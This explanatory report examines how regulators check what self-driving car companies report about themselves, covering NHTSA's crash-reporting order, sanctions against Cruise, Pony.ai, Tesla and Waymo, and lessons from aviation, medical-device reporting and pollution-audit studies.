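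The definition of "immobilised" is narrower than it looks. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and city dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved. But a car that blocks a street for twenty minutes does not seem to count as immobilised if it then drives off by itself, even if a remote worker advised it without taking the controls.

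## Does mandatory incident reporting work?

A crash is harder to hide than a disengagement. It usually leaves damage, and often an injured person, a police report or an insurance claim, so someone outside the company can reveal that it wasn't reported. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Cruise broke that order when it left the dragging out of its reports. NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects, which can lead to recalls, but it doesn't issue permits for self-driving cars.

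### Which crashes firms must report

The order binds only the companies NHTSA names in it. It named 108 in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 in May 2026. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report a crash on a public road if the crash was serious enough and the company's system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

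The 30-second window covers crashes in which the driver takes over just before the impact. Tesla's safety statistics use a five-second window, according to a letter from two senators published by Senator Markey's office (2026). If the software steers a car into a dangerous situation and the driver takes over eight seconds before the impact, the crash is reportable but does not appear in Tesla's statistics.

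The deadline starts when the company hears of a reportable crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. The company doesn't have to decide who was at fault or whether its software failed.

NHTSA relaxed several requirements in June 2025:

| Crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, goes to hospital, or is hit while walking or cycling | Report in one day, update on the tenth | Report in five days |
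| An air bag inflates | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Five days | Five days for Levels 3 to 5; no report for Level 2 |
| Any other crash at Levels 3 to 5 | Monthly report | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something |

A company must now send an update the following month if it learns new information about certain important facts, such as the severity of an injury. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. That is a good reason for a longer deadline. Dropping Level 2 tow-aways from the reporting requirement is harder to defend, because it is easy to tell whether a car needed towing, and many damaging crashes don't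 inflate an air bag.

A firm can avoid California's permits by classifying its software as Level 2, but it must still report some crashes under the order, though fewer than it otherwise would. For example, Waymo must include a crash in a monthly report if one of its cars hits a gate, but Tesla doesn't have to report the same crash in a car with a driver if nobody is hurt and no air bag inflates.

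The order remains in force until April 2028. NHTSA said in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order unchanged for now and planned to make it a permanent regulation. Waymo was still filing under the order in October 2026.

### How many reports arrive

NHTSA estimates from past filings that it will receive about 9,100 new crash reports a year, 3,704 for Level 2 systems and 5,425 for Levels 3 to 5. The agency called the Level 2 figure a high estimate. Its first published count, covering roughly the ten months to May 2022, had 392 Level 2 crashes and 130 at the higher levels.

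Tesla files most of the Level 2 reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 135 Tesla reports in March 2026, 207 in May and a record 236 in July. At July's rate, Tesla would file about 2,800 a year, roughly three-quarters of what NHTSA expects from all 43 companies that report Level 2 crashes.

### What the reports led to

NHTSA expects to spend only about 15 minutes on most reports, checking for crashes that need further investigation. The reports are most useful when several describe similar crashes. In October 2024 the agency opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of cars that had crashed while using FSD in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Any one of them might have looked like bad luck, but together they suggested that the software did not work well when the cameras' view was obscured.

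In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after 22 incidents, including collisions with gates, chains and parked cars. NHTSA had learned of some from reports under the order and of others from public sources. Waymo changed its software by that November and formally recalled 1,212 cars for the fault in May 2025. Nobody had been hurt. Police seldom write a report about a car that bumps into a chain, so NHTSA might have missed the pattern without the order. But Waymo knew about the collisions and might have fixed the software without an investigation, so the order was probably only part of the reason for the fix.

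The order misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In 2025 NHTSA learned from a news report that a Waymo had driven around a stopped school bus, and further cases emerged in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo recalled its software that December, though no collisions had been reported. In November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars because most of the known incidents had happened after the recall meant to fix the problem, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The agency's head also told companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

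NHTSA decided in May 2026 not to require reports of near misses, because reporting them would add to companies' work. It also pointed out that it reads consumer complaints and the news. Those sources worked for the school buses, because parents and schools complain, but they are less likely to reveal a near miss on an empty road at night.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because it had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Carrier Management, 2025).

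NHTSA followed up with a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists about 120 suspect reports. For some, Tesla had given the source of its knowledge as "Internal Data Process Review". NHTSA asked what that meant and when the first employee had learned of each crash. The deadline runs from that date, so a report filed six months after a crash is still on time if the company learned of the crash only that week.

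NHTSA also wrote in the letter that it had received information that customers had told Tesla about crashes involving Autopilot or FSD, and that Tesla might never have reported them. It asked for a list of every such case since August 2021. Missing reports would be more serious than late ones, because NHTSA can discover them only through someone other than Tesla.

The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If 120 reports were each 100 days late, the daily penalties would total $334 million, so the cap would apply. NHTSA has never imposed a penalty close to that cap under the order. Cruise paid $1.5 million for its incomplete reports.

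### What the public cannot see

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The agency withholds them until its chief counsel rules on the request. The senators wrote in their letter that Tesla is the only company that regularly makes these requests.

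Without a narrative, a reader can learn that a Tesla crashed with driver assistance on, but not what the software did. Lambert identified the four fatal crashes in Tesla's July filings by matching the remaining details, such as the place and time, to police statements and local news. The crashes killed seven people, three of them when a Tesla turned left across the path of a motorcycle in Maryland. Nobody had told the public that driver assistance was on in any of the four. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases in November. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two others in which the Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes, and Tesla had redacted why.

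One of Waymo's reports suggests that a company can describe a crash without giving away trade secrets. In the October 2026 report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, Waymo explains that a pickup truck was travelling the wrong way down a one-way street in Atlanta and that its trailer hit the stationary Waymo as the truck turned. The published version hides only the exact date and the street names. However, Waymo has more to gain from openness here because the account makes it look blameless.

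NHTSA receives the full text of redacted reports, so it can still investigate. But journalists and researchers can't check whether the agency has overlooked a pattern, and owners can't learn which situations to watch for.

### Why the counts can't rank companies

Companies differ greatly in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. A driverless car streams data to its operator, which usually knows about a crash within seconds. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some send their makers little or no data after a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

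Even Tesla, whose cars send back more data than most, misses many crashes. When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an air bag or similar device had deployed. Air bags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that American police record. Tesla can also miss a crash that destroys the car's antenna or happens where there is no mobile signal.

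A manufacturer must report the crashes it hears about, but it has no duty to investigate further. This gives it an incentive to collect less data, because that shortens its list of crashes. NHTSA could remove the incentive by requiring every automated system to record whether it was on during a crash and to send that record to the manufacturer.

The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, and without mileage nobody can turn the crash counts into rates. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crashes per mile fell because its mileage grew faster. Tesla's record July could mean either that FSD had become more dangerous or only that more people were using it.

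The senators asked NHTSA to collect mileage and fleet sizes. The agency has answered similar requests by saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. This is partly fair, since four similar crashes in fog deserve attention whatever the mileage. But a regulator also needs to know whether a fix has worked, which usually requires a crash rate. California now collects monthly mileage from its permit holders, which will help calculate a rate for Waymo but not for Tesla's Level 2 cars.

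### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation collects reports of near misses by making it safe to submit them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

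The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before sharing anything. If the FAA discovers a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty for anyone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

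Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the FAA noticed. Confessing to the FAA would make discovery certain, while reporting to NASA leaves the chance at one in ten and removes the likely punishment, so the pilot is better off reporting to NASA. NASA's system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about events that caused no damage and that only the people involved knew about.

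Because people choose whether to report, the system can't measure how often anything happens. If reports of planes entering the wrong runway double, pilots may be making more mistakes, or a campaign may have reminded them to file. NASA warns users not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports. The reports do, however, establish a minimum for how many times it occurred.

Good reports don't guarantee action either. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data going back to 2011 and found at least one close call a month between a helicopter and an airliner there.

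A similar channel for test drivers and remote operators could collect reports of near misses, which NHTSA does not want to demand from companies. It could not replace the order, because a company would need a much stronger incentive to reveal a defect that might trigger an expensive recall than an individual pilot needs to file a report.

### Medical devices: reports the public never saw

The FDA requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their devices, and it publishes these reports in a database that doctors and researchers use. From the late 1990s, an arrangement called alternative summary reporting let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. These summaries did not appear in the public database. Deaths still required individual reports.

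The exemptions had a sensible purpose, which was to save time writing and reading thousands of nearly identical reports. But they came to cover about 100 types of device, and most doctors didn't know the exemptions existed. Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of the hidden reporting in March 2019. In 2016, the public database listed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public database would have badly underestimated how often staplers failed.

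The FDA ended the programme that summer and released its data, about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999. Within weeks of the exposé, it also proposed stricter rules for staplers used inside the body, which it adopted in 2021. The agency had the reports all along, so the publicity probably hastened the change, although the FDA may already have been planning it. Manufacturers can still summarise some malfunctions, which avoids most of the paperwork that the old programme did, but the summaries are now public.

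### Which features matter

The best data on what reporting systems miss comes from hospitals. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of patients harmed by medical care. Doctors searched patients' records for such harm, and investigators then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured it. The systems had captured about 14% of the events. Staff had not thought most of the others needed to be reported.

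Hospitals are very different from car companies, but the study supports two features of a good rule. One is a trigger that requires no judgement about fault or cause, such as an inflated air bag or a trip to hospital. California's disengagement reports, which left that judgement to the firms, also support such a trigger. The other is an independent way to find events that nobody reported. NHTSA could compare companies' filings with police records of fatal crashes, which would at least show whether the filings were missing the worst cases.

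The evidence for short deadlines is weaker. NHTSA's experience suggests that a five-day deadline is about as useful as a one-day deadline, but the agency has published no comparison of the two. A delay of several months is worse, because evidence disappears and the manufacturer may have changed the software several times by then. The case for requiring manufacturers to update their reports rests mainly on common sense.

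The evidence for penalising false or missing reports also comes from individual cases. Cruise's punishment shows that regulators can impose such penalties, but nobody has measured whether it made other companies more honest. An honest crash report can bring an investigation or a recall, so companies still have a reason to hide crashes unless the penalty for hiding them is worse. Aviation's success with waivers is compatible with this, because a regulator can forgive honest mistakes that pilots report, as the FAA does, and still severely punish companies that conceal theirs.

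## When does suspending or revoking a permit change a firm's conduct?

Fines for bad crash reports have been small compared with the budgets of the firms that pay them. A regulator that issues permits can also stop a firm from operating, which costs the firm far more. Cruise, which had left the dragging of an injured woman out of its reports, faced both kinds of sanction. Four authorities acted against it in just over a year:

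| Date | Authority | Sanction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of the permits for deployment and driverless testing, with no end date | None |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Penalty for withholding information for 15 days; new duty to send the Commission collision reports | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order over incomplete crash reports, with two years of closer oversight | $1.5 million |
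| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors in San Francisco | Deferred prosecution over a false report, with a three-year compliance programme | $500,000 |

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds for suspending Cruise's permits. The DMV suspended the deployment permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the driverless testing permit on the grounds that Cruise's conduct had made its tests an unreasonable risk and that public safety required immediate action. The car in the crash was operating under the deployment permit, but the California DMV (2023) reasoned in its order that Cruise's driverless test cars might respond just as badly to a trapped pedestrian.

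Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force while the company waited. The police could impound any driverless test car that Cruise kept running, but the company could still test with a safety driver.

The Public Utilities Commission took much longer to penalize Cruise. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the case. In a January 2024 ruling, the Commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had kept the full facts from the Commission. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, which was the maximum penalty, according to Claims Journal (2024). NBC Bay Area reported that the Commission accepted the offer in June but kept Cruise's permit to carry passengers suspended.

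The federal settlements required Cruise to do more than pay money. Under NHTSA's consent order, Cruise had to report every 90 days on how far its cars had driven in each zip code, which traffic laws they had broken and how it had changed their software. It also had to explain which safety benchmarks would lead it to expand or shrink its service. Under the deal with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, prosecutors could revive the criminal charge if Cruise broke its promises. But General Motors (GM) stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis eleven weeks after the consent order, which left little driving to oversee.

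### What the suspension cost

The three payments total about $2.1 million. Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the suspension, according to Fortune (2023). That is about $7 million a day, so the payments equaled roughly seven hours of its losses.

The suspension had much larger effects. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in California and soon halted its services in Texas and Arizona, although California's order did not apply there. In November it recalled all 950 cars to update their software, as Newsday reported. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and in December it dismissed nine other executives, including its chief operating officer and the heads of its legal department. Lynch (2023) reports in *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens* that GM took more control of Cruise and made its own general counsel co-president.

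The day after those dismissals, Cruise announced it would lay off about 900 of its 3,800 employees. Most of the 900 worked in commercial operations and related corporate jobs, according to Shepardson, so the cuts fell mainly on the taxi business that had stopped running. GM had already said it would spend much less on Cruise in 2024. GM still spent $1.3 billion on Cruise that year, more than 600 times the fines, with almost no revenue in return. Part of that money paid for engineering that Cruise would have needed anyway, so the total doesn't measure what the suspension cost.

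Some of these changes improved Cruise's conduct. The company replaced the managers who had handled the crash, corrected four older crash reports and made its lawyers' investigation public. Prosecutors credited Cruise for the investigation and for parting with the employees responsible. The suspension's effect is hard to separate from that of the federal investigations, but the executives left and the recall took place within two months of the suspension, long before anyone fined the company.

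### Did the suspension end Cruise?

GM withdrew its funding on 10 December 2024, almost fourteen months after the DMV acted. GM (2024) blamed an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market" and the time and money needed to build up the business. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

This explanation is plausible because Cruise's losses were growing while it still had its permits, from $1.36 billion in the first nine months of 2022 to $1.9 billion in the same period of 2023. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise over nine years. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) points out that Ford and Volkswagen had also invested billions in robotaxis and then given up, and neither had gone through anything like Cruise's suspension.

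However, the suspension made both of GM's stated problems worse. Cruise went more than a year without its driverless service, so it earned little and was further from making a profit. Waymo expanded in the meantime, which accounts for part of the competition GM complained about. The suspension may have led GM to close the business sooner, but the business was probably not healthy beforehand, since GM was already finding it hard to afford.

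The crash would have damaged Cruise even if the DMV had not acted. Passengers and investors could have lost confidence after a car dragged someone along the street, and NHTSA could have demanded a recall. But Cruise kept its cars running for three weeks after the crash and stopped them when it lost its permits. The suspension therefore explains the halt much better than it explains GM's decision a year later.

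### Pony.ai and its test drivers

Pony.ai, a self-driving company, lost two California permits within about six months. On 28 October 2021, one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont while driving itself. Nobody was hurt and no other vehicle was involved. The DMV suspended the company's driverless testing permit 22 days later, on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *California Halts Pony.ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021). The DMV later took the same number of days to suspend Cruise. An "immediate" suspension takes effect as soon as the DMV orders it, but the DMV may need weeks to find out what happened.

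The suspended permit covered only ten cars, and Pony.ai could still test with a driver. The company fixed the software fault and in March 2022 agreed to recall three cars. The suspension gave it a reason to fix the fault, but so did the crash, and NHTSA was involved in the recall.

In May 2022 Pony.ai lost its other permit, which allowed testing with a driver. When the company applied to renew it, the DMV checked the drivers' records and found "numerous violations", according to a spokesperson quoted by Automotive Fleet. The problem involved three of the company's 71 test drivers, according to The Robot Report. Revoking the permit stopped all 41 of its test cars.

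There were reasons for the penalty, though it looks harsh because Pony.ai could have taken the three drivers off the road instead. A test driver is the main protection against software that is not yet safe, as the death in Tempe showed, and a firm that doesn't check driving records may be careless in other ways. The DMV was also in an unusually good position to catch the breach, because it keeps Californians' driving records and didn't have to rely on the company's word. The renewal gave it a reason to look.

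Pony.ai survived, partly because it was also building robotaxi services in China. Losing its California permits interrupted its American testing but left the rest of its business running. Cruise had no comparable business abroad, and San Francisco was its most important market. Regulators can expect the same sanction to put much more pressure on some firms than on others.

### Tesla and the word "Autopilot"

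The DMV also licenses companies to make and sell cars in California, and it used those licences against Tesla. It accused Tesla of misleading buyers from May 2021 onward by calling software that needed constant supervision "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between agencies and the firms they regulate, agreed after a five-day hearing in July 2025. According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that one of the names followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through deliberate ambiguity.

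The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department softened this in December by permanently staying the suspension of the manufacturing licence, meaning it would not take effect. The department also gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot", and said it would otherwise stop Tesla selling cars in the state for 30 days.

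Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and the DMV confirmed in February 2026 that it would not suspend Tesla's dealer or manufacturer licence (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations.

The threat worked because changing a name cost Tesla far less than losing a month of sales, and because anyone could read its advertisements, so it would almost certainly have been caught if it hadn't complied. The deadline also coincided with changes in how Tesla sold FSD, so the company may have had commercial reasons to drop "Autopilot" anyway.

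The change was narrow, though. Tesla did not have to alter its software or apply for a testing permit, and it went on defending its right to call its ride service "Robotaxi". heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reported that it also sued to overturn the ruling. Tesla kept both licences for more than two years while the case went on, because the hearing came before the penalty. Cruise lost its permits first and could ask for a hearing afterwards. Imposing the penalty first is hard on a firm that turns out to be innocent, but it is better when a product may soon hurt someone.

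### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators choose sanctions from a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion. If the firm does not respond, the regulator moves up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending the licence and finally revoking it. The regulator moves back down when the firm cooperates. The layers narrow towards the top because the regulator should need the higher sanctions less often.

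Persuasion comes first because it takes few resources and many firms will fix a problem when somebody points it out. Punishing a firm that meant well can make its managers defensive and less willing to share information. But Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion worked best when the firm knew the regulator could impose much harsher measures.

The steps also make the threat of revocation more believable. Suppose that fixing a fault would cost a firm $10 million and losing its permit would cost $400 million. If the firm thinks there is a 2% chance that the regulator would revoke the permit over a first breach, the expected loss is $8 million, so ignoring the fault is cheaper. But if the firm has already ignored a warning and a restriction, the regulator can cite that record in court and in public. Suppose this raises the chance of revocation to 50%. The expected loss is then $200 million,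 and a firm that foresees this will fix the fault at the warning stage.

But a regulator may never use its most severe sanction, because it hesitates to put people out of work or strand customers, and the firm knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only sanction was drastic would seldom be able to use it. The DMV's treatment of Tesla may be an example. Before Tesla had changed anything, the DMV gave up the suspension of its manufacturing licence, which could have stopped work at the Fremont factory, and kept only the threat to its sales.

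Smaller steps reduce this problem but don't remove it. A firm that is certain it will never lose its permit can accept fines and restrictions as long as they cost less than complying. For the threat of withdrawal to be credible, a regulator must be able to withdraw a permit without harming others too much. In San Francisco in 2023, passengers could switch from Cruise to Waymo or an ordinary taxi, and Cruise could keep developing its cars with safety drivers. The DMV might have hesitated to suspend Cruise's permits if Cruise had been the only taxi company in the city.

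Escalating penalties gradually also works poorly when the regulator cannot trust what the firm reports. In August 2023 the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a robotaxi collided with a fire truck, according to InsideEVs, and Cruise did so. That reduced the number of cars that could hurt someone but did not make the company more candid. Six weeks later, its staff failed to tell the DMV about the dragging. Moving straight to suspension was reasonable because the DMV would have had to rely on Cruise to report whether another partial restriction was working.

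### California's middle steps

In 2023 the California DMV could only ask Cruise to shrink its fleet. The DMV says that under rules that took effect in April 2026, it can order a company to shrink its fleet and can limit where the company's cars go, how fast they drive and in what weather.

The rules also give the department more warnings to act on, including the notices of noncompliance that police have been able to issue since July 2026. Before then, police had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, hands it to someone from the company at the scene, or sends it to the company. The manufacturer must then forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked it as urgent because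 the car endangered someone.

Oddly, the DMV receives the notice from the company accused of the violation. A manufacturer could fail to forward one, but the officer would know it existed, and the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit for that failure. The DMV could make this threat more effective by regularly comparing its records with police records. It can also use the notices to find repeated violations that never lead to a crash and that a company would otherwise have little reason to mention.

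Covington explains that the DMV can also send a manufacturer a "Preliminary Information Notice", which requires it to answer questions about traffic violations, operations without a permit or risky driving. A formal demand makes it easier to treat an incomplete answer, such as Cruise's missing camera views, as a breach.

Local emergency officials can close an area to a manufacturer's cars, for example around a fire, by sending the company an electronic message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit if its cars violate the closure.

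### The freeway ban on Waymo

Federal regulators had tried persuasion first. On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers about "a disturbing trend" of driverless cars getting in the way of police, ambulances and fire engines, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). But NHTSA had no permit to take away if the developers ignored the letter.

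On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered a section of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction, and on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo had tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*), so the company cannot avoid it by relabelling its trips as tests.

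Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. But the DMV objected that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company had taken corrective action and accepted earlier restrictions. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already halted its freeway rides in the state once that year over safety problems. That pause had not solved the problem, and Ayres and Braithwaite would have a regulator move up to a more severe sanction in such a case.

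The ban immediately changed where the cars drove, both in California and elsewhere. Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where its cars had used them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cruise had likewise stopped in Texas and Arizona after California suspended its permits. Both companies used much the same software everywhere, so a fault that worried one regulator was a problem in every state. If they had kept driving elsewhere, they would also have risked a crash from a fault they had been told about.

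It is too early to know whether Waymo has fixed the fault. The ban lasts until Waymo has corrected the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Until then, Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, though trips are slower. The ban's limited scope made it easier for the DMV to act before anyone was hurt. The DMV had waited for a crash before acting against Cruise and Pony.ai, and it would have struggled to justify shutting down Waymo's whole service over cars that had not hit anyone.

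## Who can check what a firm reports about itself?

California could act against Waymo partly because Highway Patrol officers had seen what one of its cars did. Few outsiders can see inside a factory or an AI company, so regulators often rely on an auditor to check the firm's figures. The firm usually chooses and pays that auditor, who may lose its business by reporting bad news. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this dependence matters and what happens when it is removed.

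### The Gujarat trial

Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report and could serve the same plant for only three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

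Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system in 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
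- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

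Late in the second year, the colleges re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

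Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For organic waste in water, a difference of that size is roughly 43 milligrams per litre, at a time when the limit was 30.

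The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of this reduction, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is probably because honest audits changed what plants did when the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit.

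The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the high readings were real, because those plants had a history of violations. The fall in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The new system also didn't increase the share of plants that submitted audits, and roughly a third in each group submitted none in a given year.

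The researchers tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy bonuses as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no comparison group for the bonuses alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee without doing more work, and if re-checks were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again.

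The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

### Automatic readings and announced tests

China dealt with false pollution figures by removing local officials from the reporting process. These officials used to pass readings from air-monitoring stations to the central government, which judged their performance partly by those readings. Starting in 2012, the government installed equipment that sent the data directly to Beijing.

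*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared readings at 654 stations just before and after Chinese cities switched to automatic air pollution monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher, but satellites recorded no matching change in the air. Cities switched on different dates, so a single national event could not explain the jump. Better equipment may account for part of it, so officials may not have deliberately hidden the full 35%. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that people had been taking too few precautions because they trusted the old figures.

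Accurate readings can still mislead if people know in advance when the instruments will be on. Many American monitoring sites measured particle pollution only one day in six, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellite data from 2001 to 2013, and found that particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. Weekly patterns in pollution cannot explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on a different weekday each time. Local governments probably contributed to the gap, since it was larger when an area was at greater risk of breaking federal limits, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days.

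An average gap of 1.6% is small and would matter mainly to places close to the limit. But it is measured across whole cities, where most drivers and businesses had no idea which days counted. A single firm that controls its own product can create a much larger gap, as Volkswagen did with its defeat device until road tests exposed it.

The problems in the two studies need different remedies. If officials in China changed the numbers after the measurements, surprise tests would not have helped. The numbers in American cities were already accurate, so sending data directly to Washington would have made no difference there. A regulator that relies on announced tests therefore needs to control the data and also measure at times the firm cannot predict. Even in Gujarat's improved audits, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder that day.

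### What insiders add

An employee may know the cause of a problem that an instrument detects. Road tests of Volkswagen's cars, for example, revealed a problem, but its cause remained unclear until an employee spoke up.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of financial markets (7%), although both were supposed to look for fraud. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each. But the study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, and the same researchers later estimated that about two-thirds go undetected. Most of the cases concerned money, so safety violations may follow a different pattern.

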